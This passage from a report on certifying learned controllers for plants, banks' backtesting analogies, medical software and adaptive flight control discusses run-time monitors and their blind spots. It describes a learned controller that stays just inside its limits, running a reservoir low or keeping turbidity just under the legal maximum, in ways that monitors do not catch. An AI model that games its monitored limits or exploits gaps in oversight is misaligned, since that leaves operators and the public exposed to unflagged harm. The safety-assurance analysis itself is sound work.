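These are strong results for performance, but Hè and colleagues did not test safety limits. Their search also proves only that the worst case is at least as bad as the one it found, so a regulator could not treat the remaining 3.8% as an upper limit. For a physical plant, the search is probably the most useful part of the study, because it finds difficult test conditions that the developer might not think of.

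### What monitors miss

A monitor checks only the quantities someone chose, so it won't detect damp air in a cooling plant with no humidity limit. If the monitor and the controller use the same faulty sensor, both will treat a dangerous temperature as normal.

ASTM's standard applies only where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can correct it. A learned controller might let a reservoir run low to save on pumping, while keeping it above the minimum. If the power then failed, the monitor would detect the falling level but the fallback could not refill the reservoir. The trigger level therefore has to be based on how much water the town would need during a power cut, which is harder to work out than the delay in a cooling system.

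A monitor also does not prevent gradual harm within the limits. A waterworks controller that keeps turbidity just under the legal limit all year would never trigger it. ASTM warns designers not to substitute run-time protection for a well-designed controller. An operator should treat frequent switching as a sign that the controller needs attention.

### Counting exceedances in service

Once a controller is running, the plant's records can help check its threshold. Bank regulators use trading records in a similar way. Large banks use their own models to calculate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the international standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements, regulators sort these models by how many times the actual loss exceeded the calculated one in 250 days. A sound model should average 2.5 such exceptions over that period.

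The zones are green for 0 to 4 exceptions, amber for 5 to 9, and red for 10 or more. The table gives the chance of landing in each zone, assuming the days are independent.

| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as promised | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A sound model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and BIS gives the chance of exactly five exceptions as 6.7%. Automatically penalizing models at five exceptions would therefore penalize many sound ones. But a model with twice its stated exception rate stays green 44% of the time, so a green result is fairly weak evidence that a model is sound.

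The amber zone deals with this uncertainty. The supervisor makes the bank hold more capital, and the bank has to document and explain every exception, according to the copy of the rules from SIF, the Swiss government's office for international finance. The Saudi central bank's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* encourages a bank in this zone to present more information about its model before the supervisor acts. A red result almost certainly means the model is faulty.

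Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), US banks had to count their exceptions themselves, once a quarter, over the previous 250 business days.

An operator could do the same for a learned controller. If a cooling plant's margin is meant to keep the water within its operating limit on 99% of days, the operator can count exceedances over 250 days and use the same zones. For other periods, SAMA says to calculate the zone boundaries from the binomial distribution, which also works for other promised rates. The regulator doesn't need to know how the developer chose the margin.

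Counting exceedances has two weaknesses that matter more for a plant than for this comparison of bank models. It treats a tiny exceedance and a disastrous one alike, so the regulator should also set an upper limit that the plant must never pass. It is also slow to reveal a fault. If a fault raised the exceedance rate to 10%, the plant would take 50 days on average to reach five exceedances, so a run-time monitor has to deal with anything that could do serious harm before then. Exceedances also tend to cluster in heatwaves or storms, which makes a sound controller more likely to have a bad year than the table suggests.

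### Why a test result lapses after retraining

A test result applies only to the version of the controller that the developer tested. Retraining can change the controller's decisions in any state, including states it handled correctly before, so 3,000 trials of Monday's version without a violation don't count as trials of Tuesday's. The cooling controllers that retrained every day would have needed new tests every day.

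A record of exceedances can mix results from different versions of a controller. If the controller changes monthly, 250 days of readings cover eight or nine versions. If seven versions had no exceedances, the combined record could hide that a new one has already had four.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that a conventional safety case depends on predictions made during design, which learning can invalidate. They propose that the developer instead show that the system is always in one of four conditions: working in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state.

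The outline is sensible, but Bragg and Habli don't say what evidence would support it. The hardest part is showing that a controller changes safely, although training and testing each new version away from the plant would make this easier.

### Approved plans for changing medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit power to do this in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts:

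- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need one.

For software that adjusts insulin doses, a plan might allow retraining on new patients' data but not a change in the target blood sugar. It might also require each retrained version to pass the same tests, with no more time at dangerously low blood sugar than the original version. By approving the plan, the agency would approve these pass marks as well as the retraining.

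The arrangement, like the nuclear regulator's approval of calculation methods, works only if the company keeps to the approved terms, which Maine Yankee's operator failed to do. Most medical devices with AI interpret images rather than control equipment, so experience with these plans provides little evidence so far about learned controllers.

### Adaptive flight control

Aviation engineers faced the problem of self-adjusting controllers long before modern machine learning. On 15 November 1967, an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its control system adjusted its own gain, which determines how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error, by raising the gain until it detected a small oscillation and then lowering the gain.

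An electrical disturbance had affected the controls, and Adams, who may have been disoriented or misread an instrument, let the aircraft turn away from its direction of flight. It went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound, came out of it, and then began to pitch violently up and down. The control system should have reduced the gain but did not, and the forces tore the aircraft apart.

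The adaptive system did not cause the spin but failed after it, in conditions very different from those in which it normally worked. The aircraft was on its 65th flight and had used the same type of control system since its first. By the formula for clean trials, 64 flights without a loss show only that the loss rate is below about 4.6% per flight, even if all the flights are alike.

Airliners normally avoid the problem by using gains that engineers calculate in advance for each combination of speed and altitude. The controls still adapt to the conditions, but engineers can test every setting before the aircraft enters service. A developer could do something similar with a learned controller by training several versions for different conditions and deciding in advance how to choose between them.

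NASA has continued to study systems that adapt in flight, and in the 2000s it flew neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter with the conventional controls as a fallback. Rockwell Collins and SIFT, two firms that studied certification for NASA, pointed out in 2015 that civil aviation's certification process expects engineers to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it operates. A controller that learns in flight does not fit that process.

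Run-time protection is one way around this problem. Nagarajan and colleagues describe NASA's Traveler project, which examined how to combine several monitors and when a change to the unproven software should require new certification. The project's results influenced the revised ASTM standard.

One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A monitor can switch to a proven recovery function, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot if that fails. Another is an adaptive neural network that has flown an experimental aircraft over two decades, with a human safety pilot ready to take over. Both examples depend on a fallback that works in time, without proving that the learned part is safe. At a chemical plant, an operator who is watching 20 other screens might not react in time.

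A monitor on the X-15 might have detected that the gain was still high during a violent oscillation and switched to a fixed gain. This would have saved Adams only if the controller could have controlled the aircraft at that gain in a steep dive at several times the speed of sound. ASTM's standard would require the designer to establish that before relying on the fallback at that speed.
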